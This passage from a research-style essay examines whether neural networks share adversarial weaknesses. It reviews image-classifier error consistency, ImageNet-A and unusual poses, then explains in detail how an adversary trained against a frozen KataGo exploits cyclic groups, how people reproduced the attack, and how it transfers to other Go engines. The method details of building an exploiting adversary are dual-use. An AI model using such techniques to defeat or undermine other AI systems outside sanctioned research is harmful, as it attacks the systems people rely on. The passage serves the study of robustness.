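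The correction for chance assumes that all pictures are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 10% are so blurred or badly labelled that every model fails on them. On the remaining 90%, two models make unrelated errors and are each right eight times out of nine. Each still scores 80% overall, but they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the pictures, and κ is 0.44. Differences in difficulty between pictures can therefore produce a fairly high κ on their own.

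Comparing the networks with people helps separate these possibilities, because a picture that is hard in itself should be hard for people too. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same pictures to people and to 16 convolutional networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

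On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was modelled on the primate visual system. The highest κ between any two networks was 0.79, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings. Networks from different families agreed strongly, though less on average than networks from the same family.

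Such results can't be explained by difficulty that people also experience, so the networks must have had something in common that people lacked, despite their quite different designs. This supports the LessWrong comment better than many transfer rates do, because nobody built the pictures to fool a particular network. But all sixteen networks learned from ImageNet, so the experiment can't show whether networks trained on different data would agree as much.

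### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Geirhos and colleagues could not explain why networks that differ considerably inside make such similar errors. The internal differences may be superficial. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, despite differences in design, data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

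Researchers compare two models by giving them the same inputs and comparing the resulting representations. A local measure checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs in one model with those in the other.

The most serious criticism of these measures is that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores by itself, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that remain after shuffling breaks the match between the two models' inputs. The apparent convergence on global measures then largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in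 *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global trend because it was applied to the best score over many pairs of layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

Other evidence suggests that similar representations need not reflect similar learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, so a high score can come from architecture before a model has learned anything. The drop may not mean that training makes models less alike, because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection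 that what the hypothesis counts as genuine representation may be spurious correlation.

Two networks that agree on which images are neighbours could make the same mistakes. If both place an unusual picture of a bus among pictures of ploughs, both will probably misclassify it. But researchers usually measure this agreement without checking whether the models make the same errors. Error consistency is therefore more direct evidence about the LessWrong commenter's conclusion than similar internal features are.

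### Familiar objects in strange poses

The closest counterparts to ring positions in the image literature are pictures of familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, to render them from any angle and distance. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, recognised 83% of the views in common poses, but only about 3% of those in random poses for a typical object. Rotating an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network recognised could be enough to make it fail.

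For each object, Alcorn and colleagues then selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. For a typical object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. YOLOv3, which locates objects in images and was trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be tested on.

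These are among the highest transfer figures in the literature, but in a separate test AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, whether or not they had fooled Inception-v3. Selecting the poses that fooled Inception-v3 therefore made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. The result shows that both networks are broadly weak on unusual poses, but it is little evidence that a particular failure of one predicts a failure of the other. Some of the poses may also be hard for people, and Alcorn and colleagues call the task of classifying an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

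When the networks misclassified the same image, they usually gave it different wrong labels. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's had the same label as Inception-v3's. Those rates are still far above the 0.1% expected from choosing at random among the 999 wrong classes, perhaps simply because a bus seen from below looks more like some classes than others.

Gaps in the training data are a likely cause. People tend to photograph objects from familiar angles, and Alcorn and colleagues found evidence that ImageNet lacks many of the unusual ones. The network did much better on balls, which look similar from every side. Training AlexNet on unusual poses of the 30 objects reduced its error rate on them from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still failed 89.2% of the time on other objects from the same classes. The extra training had only slightly improved its ability to recognise a new object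 from an unusual angle.

### Photographs selected because ResNet-50 failed

Rendered objects on a plain background might be difficult because they are artificial. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used unaltered photographs instead. They downloaded pictures labelled by website users and discarded any that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly, even after cropping. They also discarded pictures for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, then chose clear pictures by hand from the remainder. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 entered the final collection, ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

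On ordinary photographs from these classes, classifiers usually scored at least 90%, but they scored lower on ImageNet-A. If their errors were unrelated to those of the ResNet-50s, the two scores should have been about the same.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained to recognise scenes | 1.56% |
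| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90%. The comparison somewhat favors people, because human reviewers removed unclear photographs while the automatic filter removed those that were easy for ResNet-50. But this does not explain why the other networks also did so badly. Many errors seemed to involve similar shortcuts. Networks mistook feeders for hummingbirds and snow for shovels, apparently because each pair often appears together in training pictures.

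Shared failures can also diminish without adversarial training. Pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as much data raised its accuracy by 9 percentage points, and changes of architecture produced larger gains. DeiT-base was also trained with Mixup, which blends pictures and their labels, so its architecture may not account for all of its gain. Mixup alone added about 4 points for a ResNet. All of these networks date from about 2021 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to how well current classifiers do.

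Training ResNet-50 further on four-fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the remaining fifth. If one simple fault had caused most of the errors, this training would probably have helped more. ImageNet-A probably contains many different rare situations, whereas every ring position in Go has the same basic feature.

### Tiny changes and rare configurations

A tiny alteration often exploits a pattern that several networks have learned, while a strange pose can fool them because they learned too little about such views. The remedies also differ. Adversarial training protects a network against small alterations, but it slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on unusual poses helped, but mainly with the objects included in the training.

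Rare configurations also need a different control. An upside-down bus has no unaltered original, so researchers can't limit the count to pictures that the receiving network classified correctly before alteration. They have to measure how often the network fails on other unusual views, as the result with AlexNet shows.

Like the strange poses, rings are rare in training, since they seldom arise in self-play, but the two cases differ in the number of possible answers. A classifier that has to guess among 1,000 classes will almost always be wrong, so several classifiers can fail on the same picture simply because none of them has learned anything useful about it. A Go engine only has to judge which of two players is winning, so a guess would be right about half the time. If several engines are confidently wrong about the same rings, the rarity of rings in training can't fully explain it. The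 engines must also share a tendency to favour the wrong side, perhaps because they apply a rule of thumb that works in ordinary positions.

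## How does the cyclic attack beat KataGo?

Someone attacking an image classifier can edit the picture directly, but a Go player can change the board only through legal moves. Because KataGo chooses every second move, a position that it misjudges is useful to an opponent only if KataGo's own moves help produce it. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained had to lead KataGo into such positions, and it found the rings during training.

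### Training the adversary

The researchers allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but not to use its weights. They kept the network frozen, so KataGo could not learn from its defeats.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. They trained the adversary only on data from its own turns, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

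The adversary's search also had to differ from KataGo's. When an engine looks ahead, it explores the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined after c, and π(c) is the probability that the policy gives to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the policy rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search reverses the rule to look for the most damaging reply. The adversary's search instead draws each reply at random from KataGo's policy.

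The adversary can plan to exploit KataGo's mistakes because its search predicts KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy. Suppose a trap fails if KataGo defends and wins if KataGo plays elsewhere, and KataGo's policy gives the defence a probability of 5%. An ordinary search finds the defence and rejects the trap, while the adversary's search gives the trap a 95% chance of working. That figure is correct only if KataGo plays directly from its policy, without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they trained with the policy-only version.

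The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong KataGo, so the researchers gave it a curriculum of 28 opponents. The first was an early KataGo checkpoint playing without search, and the adversary advanced to a later checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers repeatedly raised that network's search budget, up to 131,072 visits. Most of these stages required a win rate of 75%.

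Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo's network took at least 15,881 days on the same chip, so the adversary used about 14.0% of that minimum. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but the later ones took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so long before each move.

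A commenter under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* pointed out that most attacks on image classifiers take seconds. The team attacking KataGo, by contrast, nearly gave up before its attack began to work. Many Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

### The first attack exploited a scoring rule

The first adversary the team trained won without using rings. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner, placed a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo then passed too and lost.

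Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. These games used Tromp–Taylor rules, a computer ruleset that leaves such stones on the board and gives neither player points for an empty area that touches both colours. KataGo therefore got no points for most of its territory. The researchers had switched off the settings that make KataGo play as people do, which some people suspected had caused it to pass. They had also set it to use Tromp–Taylor rules, which were common in its training. KataGo won only three games in a sample of 250, although its value output after its last move always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

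This adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against it when KataGo played without search. It stopped winning when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits. The team also patched the flaw by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The patch created a smaller flaw, which another adversary learned to exploit. It appears in some standoffs where the right choice is to pass, because whichever side moves first loses its stones. But repeating the main training against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack, which also works without the patch.

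### One game, move by move

FAR AI, a research organisation that took part in the work, has published a game in its *Game analysis* with comments by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert. The patched KataGo played Black, using 1,600 visits per move, against an earlier version of the cyclic adversary.

The adversary's opening was poor. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that KataGo, playing Black, had a large advantage. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, but it would become the inside of the ring. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this later made KataGo less likely to answer moves in the centre, because it was already strong there.

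On move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a loop around the inside group, while the adversary built a wall around the loop, trapping it between the wall and the inside group.

KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

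In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The estimate can also swing back and forth, as it did in a second game from FAR AI, which KataGo played without the patch at 4,096 visits. It was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. During these swings the players were in a ko fight, in which each side can recapture a single stone only after playing elsewhere.

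### Win rates with and without search

The main tests used one KataGo network, b40c256-s11840935168, which FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* describes as the latest with a reliable rating at the time. It had not been trained on positions made to expose the ring flaw. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Hand-written patch against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
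|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits. At ten million visits, one move can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

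The last two rows are less certain than the others. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, and the difference between the two rows could be chance. An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% instead, but no whole number of wins in 50 games produces that figure. In the largest test, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

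Even so, the win rates may understate how often KataGo misjudges the ring, because the adversary sometimes loses from a winning position. It lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but in five of those it had a winning position and made a mistake. When the researchers gave it the more compute-intensive search, which simulates KataGo's own search, it found the right move in all five positions. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. The adversary may itself have misjudged the ring in some of its losses.

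The attack also worked on a larger KataGo network, with 60 blocks of layers, that the adversary had not trained against. The adversary won all 50 games at 200 visits against the last version of this network from before KataGo began training on ring positions. KataGo's networks all learn from one shared pool of self-play games, so this result is weaker evidence about separately trained networks than it may seem.

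The attack transferred poorly to the early checkpoint at the start of the curriculum, although that network was far weaker. When the adversary's win rate against this checkpoint began to fall during training, the adversary was still capturing mostly large groups without rings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the checkpoint judged those groups no better than later networks did, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its stones. If so, the networks shared the weakness even though the attack transferred poorly.

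### Why does more search help so little?

Search usually uncovers a network's mistake because the value estimates begin to fall a few moves into a bad line. When the group forms a ring, the estimates may stay near 99% until just before the capture, so the search cannot distinguish the losing line from thousands of harmless ones until it reaches the capture. The problem is worse if the policy rarely suggests the defensive move, because the search then seldom tries it.

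The number of possible lines grows quickly with their length. If the search considered five plausible moves at every turn, it would have to check 5⁶ = 15,625 lines of six moves and 5⁸ = 390,625 lines of eight. Real searches are more selective, but each extra move still makes the capture harder to find.

The adversary's training fits this explanation. After about 220 million steps, the adversary usually won by capturing a large group that KataGo could have saved up to the last moment. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It didn't beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits until near 500 million steps, when its traps had become longer.

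Wang and colleagues measured the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against KataGo at lower search budgets, and 8.4 moves in 25 of the final adversary's wins at ten million visits. The adversary had probably learned to favour longer traps, but a deep search is also more likely to find the defence against a shorter trap, which makes shorter traps less likely to appear among the wins.

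More search does help. The researchers took ten positions from the earlier adversary's wins in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, and eight at 500,000. Because the positions were fixed, the improvement can't be due to KataGo forming fewer rings or to the adversary predicting its replies less accurately. But in five positions from the final adversary's wins against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

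A person can judge a capturing race by counting liberties instead of reading out the moves. A commenter under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* gives the example of a race between a group with 23 liberties and one with 22, which would take more than twenty moves to read out. If KataGo's network gets the count wrong, the search has to find the result through a very long calculation.

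### People can use the attack, and beat the adversary

The adversary plays badly against opponents without this weakness. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play against it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet the adversary loses to an amateur. If it played better Go than KataGo, it should have beaten amateurs easily, so its wins must come from a particular weakness in KataGo. The comparison is not quite fair, because the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. But the adversary had only narrow success against KataGo's own checkpoints, so a better model of human play probably would not have helped much.

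Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help during the game. *Human games* identifies this opponent as b18c384nbt-uec, a newer network that should be at least as strong as the one in the main tests.

In that game, Pelrine had his inside group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake was failing to protect the ring once it was in danger. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when the stones could no longer escape.

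He also won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available there. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls the opponent KataGo, but it was a customised version unconnected with the researchers. In the game he lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. According to Mezha.Media, he described the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

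*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives human players correspondingly loose instructions. The inside group doesn't need to live, as long as the engine's surrounding stones can't break out to the rest of the board. Players should start filling the ring's liberties even if they appear to be losing the race on an accurate count, because the engine will often make small, non-urgent moves elsewhere.

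Pelrine won from different openings and against different KataGo networks, without being able to consult KataGo's policy as the adversary does. An attack that depended on one exact sequence of moves would have failed when KataGo replied differently, so the weakness must cover a broad class of ring positions. This makes it reasonable to test other engines for the same weakness, even those against which the adversary wins few games.

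## Do other Go engines have the same weakness?

David Wu found the same weakness in other engines before any adversary exploited it. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread about the attack, he wrote as lightvector that he had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years earlier, and that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. Engines modelled on AlphaZero frequently misjudged "two-headed dragons", which are rings that can stay alive on eyes that would be false in an ordinary group. The adversary was new in that it steered games toward such positions. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until they had trained the adversary.

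### The evidence for each engine

The evidence is much stronger for some engines than for others.

| Engine | Games won by the unchanged adversary | Games won by people using the ring attack | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 (6.1%) | A win at 100,000 visits, and 6 of 9 games at 4,096 | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 (3.5%) | Reported, without scores | Yes |
| FineArt | No published test | Reported, without scores | Yes, in a video |
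| Sai | No published test | Reported, without scores | None reported |
| Golaxy | No published test | Listed as open to the attack, without games | Yes, in a video |
| MiniGo | No published test | None reported | Yes |

A win against an engine from an empty board is the best evidence that it has the weakness, because a misjudged test position shows that the network is wrong about that position but not that the engine would lose a game.

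Wang and colleagues let Leela Zero use up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000, while the adversary used its usual 600. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which plays at roughly the level of the best humans. A weaker ELF network with the same amount of search had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The adversary won few games, so the 95% confidence intervals for its win rates are wide, about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

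*Transfer*, the attack team's page on these games, gives the scores of two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. The adversary owned the entire board at the end of both games, and these are the largest possible margins for Black and White, since the board has 361 points and White receives 6.5 extra. The team had switched off resignation, and Leela Zero apparently played on until it had lost everything, which took 625 moves in one game and 778 in the other. The final scores therefore don't show what originally lost Leela Zero the game, but Tony Wang says the adversary won all these games by capturing rings.

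Pelrine then attacked Leela Zero himself. In his win at 100,000 visits, he had set up the inside group by move 61. At move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the ring, and by move 156 he had succeeded. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't detect the danger and resigned after move 199. *Human games* also reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He won 14 of 15 against the KataGo bot on KGS, but nine games are too few to tell whether Leela Zero is harder to attack.

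In the 2023 LessWrong exchange, Tony Wang cited a video that showed KataGo and the Chinese engines FineArt and Golaxy misjudging ring positions. Wang and colleagues have since reported that other players independently reproduced the human attack against FineArt, Sai, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, but gave no scores or search settings. That list does not include Golaxy. *Vision transformer*, a later page by the team, includes it among the engines that cyclic attacks work against, but describes no game.

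The evidence for MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero, comes from Wu. He entered ring positions by hand into MiniGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo and read their policy and value outputs. He reports that all three "very massively misevaluate" these positions, as KataGo does, but doesn't say how many positions he tried or how wrong the estimates were. Positions known to fool KataGo might also be difficult for some reason other than the ring. Breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the position unchanged would test this. Wu did so for KataGo, and its misjudgement disappeared, but he doesn't mention doing it for the other engines.

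Wu believes that all current AlphaZero-type networks misjudge rings. No published evidence contradicts this, but someone who tested an engine and found no flaw would be less likely to write about it.

### Why did the adversary win so few games?

The unchanged adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits but only a few percent against two other engines with the same weakness. The other engines searched more, but that explains little of the difference, because KataGo still lost 82% of its games to the adversary at a million visits.

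Wu thinks the main reason is that the adversary trained only against KataGo. He adds that engines differ in style, so some may happen to play moves that interfere with a ring.

For most of the game, the adversary's position is objectively lost, and KataGo could ruin its plan in many ways. KataGo does not detect the danger, so it has no particular reason to choose a move that ruins the plan over another that also seems to keep its lead. During training, the adversary learned which of these nearly equal moves KataGo tends to choose. It can therefore rely on a plan with many refutations if KataGo is unlikely to play any of them, but another engine might play one by accident.

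Small differences in habit can have a large effect because the trap takes so long to build. In the game that Pelrine annotated for FAR AI, KataGo made about 57 moves between the start of the encirclement and the point where it could no longer save the ring. Suppose KataGo has a 0.05% chance of accidentally ruining the plan on each move, while another engine has a 5% chance. The probability that the plan survives all 57 moves is then

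KataGo: (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁷ ≈ 0.97

other engine: (1 − 0.05)⁵⁷ ≈ 0.05

The two rates are invented, but they show that engines can misjudge rings equally badly and still lose very different shares of their games.

Wu has also noticed that the adversary often makes several serious mistakes after reaching a winning position. KataGo is unlikely to punish them, so the adversary never learns that they are mistakes, but a different engine may respond in a way that saves the ring. Even KataGo sometimes escapes like this. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo, and in all of them the adversary had built a ring or a ring missing one stone. In four games the adversary failed to make an available capture. In the other six KataGo broke out of the encirclement, usually with moves it might have played just to finish off a game it was winning.

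The team's first adversary, which exploited the scoring rule, became specialised in this way. For much of its training, it won over 90% of its games against both the latest KataGo network and an older, weaker one. But as it continued to train against the latest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

The adversary's search also modeled the wrong opponent. It predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy even when playing Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, because connecting it to those engines would have required a lot of extra programming. Tony Wang was not sure that accurate predictions would have helped much. The adversary's own network would still have learned its moves from games against KataGo.

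People who use the attack tend to play differently from the adversary. According to Wu, most are less reliable than the adversary against a particular engine because they haven't memorised how it usually replies. As they improve, they learn to choose plans that fewer replies can upset, and once they are winning, they close off nearly every escape. These plans depend less on how a particular opponent replies, which may be why Pelrine could beat Leela Zero regularly and the adversary couldn't.

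Wu also predicted that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat them consistently. Nobody appears to have tried this with either engine, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a vision-transformer engine they had built. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, while a version trained further against that engine won 78% at 65,536 visits. A low win rate for an unchanged adversary is therefore poor evidence that an engine is safe from the attack.

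### What does a 3.5% win rate imply?

Tony Wang argued that even 3.5% is far too high for a player as weak as the adversary. He used the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference. If the weaker player's rating is d points lower, its expected share of wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

and therefore

d = 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.035, the rating gap is 576 points. The world's top-ranked human was rated 3,828 at the time, so someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,250, enough for the top 250. Since ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, Wang reasoned that the adversary's results should indicate the level of a top professional or better. But Wang, a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary himself.

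The gap is uncertain because there were few games. The confidence interval for the win rate corresponds to a gap of about 420 to 770 points. Giving ELF OpenGo the same rating as the best human also probably understates its strength. Wang and colleagues estimate elsewhere that its rating is at least 4,395 with this network and amount of search. That would put the adversary at about 3,820, level with the best human.

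The calculation is questionable because Elo assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. The adversary violates this assumption by beating KataGo but losing to amateurs, so the 3,250 figure does not measure how well it plays Go.

Wang's argument holds despite the objection because it works by contradiction. If ELF OpenGo had lost those five games to ordinary good play, the adversary would have to play like a professional, but it ranked only about 17 kyu on KGS. Even GNU Go, an older program with a stronger KGS rank of 10 or 11 kyu, is about 2,100 Elo points weaker than a version of AlphaZero with 800 visits. The Elo formula predicts about one win in 180,000 games across that gap. Elo is unreliable over such large gaps, and the adversary's rank may understate its skill, but five wins in 142 games is still far more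 than general skill can explain.

We can tell from the win rate alone only that ELF OpenGo has some flaw the adversary can exploit. A misunderstanding about scoring, like the one behind the team's first attack on KataGo, could have produced the same win rate. We need the game records to identify the flaw as the ring weakness.

### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

Rings are not the only thing that several engines get wrong. Wang and colleagues list other known failures, drawing largely on discussions with Wu.

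A ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. The attacker threatens to capture a group on the next move, the defender escapes by adding a stone, and the attacker renews the threat. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge or enemy stones and dies, or connects to friendly stones and escapes. Each player has only one sensible move at each step, but a ladder can last for dozens of moves, and its outcome depends on stones on the far side of the board. Many engines misjudge ladders, especially early in training or with little search, and some mistakes remain at thousands of visits. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu wrote separate code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network.

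Engines also occasionally miss that a very large group is one or two moves from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wu reduced this problem in KataGo by giving the network liberty counts as an additional input.

The Flying Dagger is an extremely complicated corner opening, and some variations require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu added many variations to KataGo's training, but other engines still play some of them badly. Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer engine lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying this opening.

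Tony Wang took these failures, together with the cyclic-group weakness, as a sign that such engines share a set of flaws. Ladders are good evidence for this view, because people can read them easily and independently trained networks often can't. The Flying Dagger is weaker evidence, because people find it hard too. A mistake there is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and engines may share it only because the right moves are hard to find.

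A list of well-known failures also exaggerates how much engines have in common, because a mistake that many engines make is more likely to become well known than one that only a single engine makes. Some failures vary greatly even between versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game to it, while the latest network lost 45% of its games as Black. Both networks were much harder to beat this way with four or more search visits.

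### Meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games, a closer Go equivalent of an adversarial photograph. They attacked KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI.

They used KataGo with 800 visits to decide whether a stone was meaningless. A stone qualified if adding it, without counting it as a move, changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They placed stones only in areas that already clearly belonged to one player. When they added two stones, one was black and one was white.

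An attack on the value output succeeded if the network was right about the original position s and badly wrong about the altered position s′. With v for the network's estimate and V for the examiner's, the conditions were

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

An attack on the policy output succeeded if the network's top-ranked move was sound before the change but reduced the winning chances by at least 0.5 afterwards. Lan and colleagues gave the examiner the best move from the original position as a hint, in case KataGo's network misled the examiner too.

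A typical game had about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. But V(s′) can differ from V(s) by at most 0.1, so a successful attack must move the network's estimate v(s′) at least 0.4 away from V(s). This condition can be checked without using the examiner again, and it eliminated more than 99% of the positions.

The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one successful attack. The attacks used up to two stones against the networks without search. The stricter columns require an error of at least 0.7 instead of 0.5.

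| Engine | Wrong estimate | Wrong estimate, stricter | Losing move | Losing move, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

These percentages are high partly because the attack counts as successful if it works on just one of hundreds of thousands of positions. The engines differ more in how many positions the attack had to try. To find an estimate wrong by at least 0.5, it tried an average of 40 positions for CGI, about 6,000 for KataGo, 11,000 for ELF OpenGo and 38,000 for Leela Zero. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four, and its policy output was the hardest to fool, but its value output was easier to fool than that of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

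Lan and colleagues tested how search affects KataGo, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits, adding two stones could still make KataGo's estimate badly wrong in 58% of the games and make it choose a losing move in 68%. Adding one stone made it choose a losing move in 21%, down from 84% without search. Search thus helps after far fewer visits than it does with rings, where KataGo chose losing moves in some positions even after a billion visits.

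Most of the altered positions fully met the definition of an adversarial example. Three amateurs quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 of the 100 positions they examined. When they knew the best move in the original position, they also recognised the network's new choice as a mistake in every case. When the engine used search, its mistakes were subtler, and the amateurs recognised only 70% of them.

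Part of the weakness concerns the order of moves. These networks receive the recent moves as well as the current board, and the added stones appear to be the latest moves. Lan and colleagues found that the networks rely too heavily on the last move. When they also had KataGo evaluate the same board with the recent moves reordered and averaged the two policies, one-stone attacks succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%, and attacks with up to two stones in 89% instead of 100%.

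Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic, since it implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could use the attack in a game, but the network still misjudges the position.

All four networks therefore have weaknesses of this general kind, but the experiment does not show that they fail on the same positions. Lan and colleagues searched for altered positions separately for each engine and did not test whether positions that fooled one engine also fooled the others. An equivalent study of image classifiers would find adversarial examples for all four classifiers without measuring a transfer rate.

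## Why do Go networks misjudge cyclic groups?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the most developed explanation. In the LessWrong thread, he proposed that the networks learn a rule for judging groups that works on almost any shape but counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group closes into a large ring.

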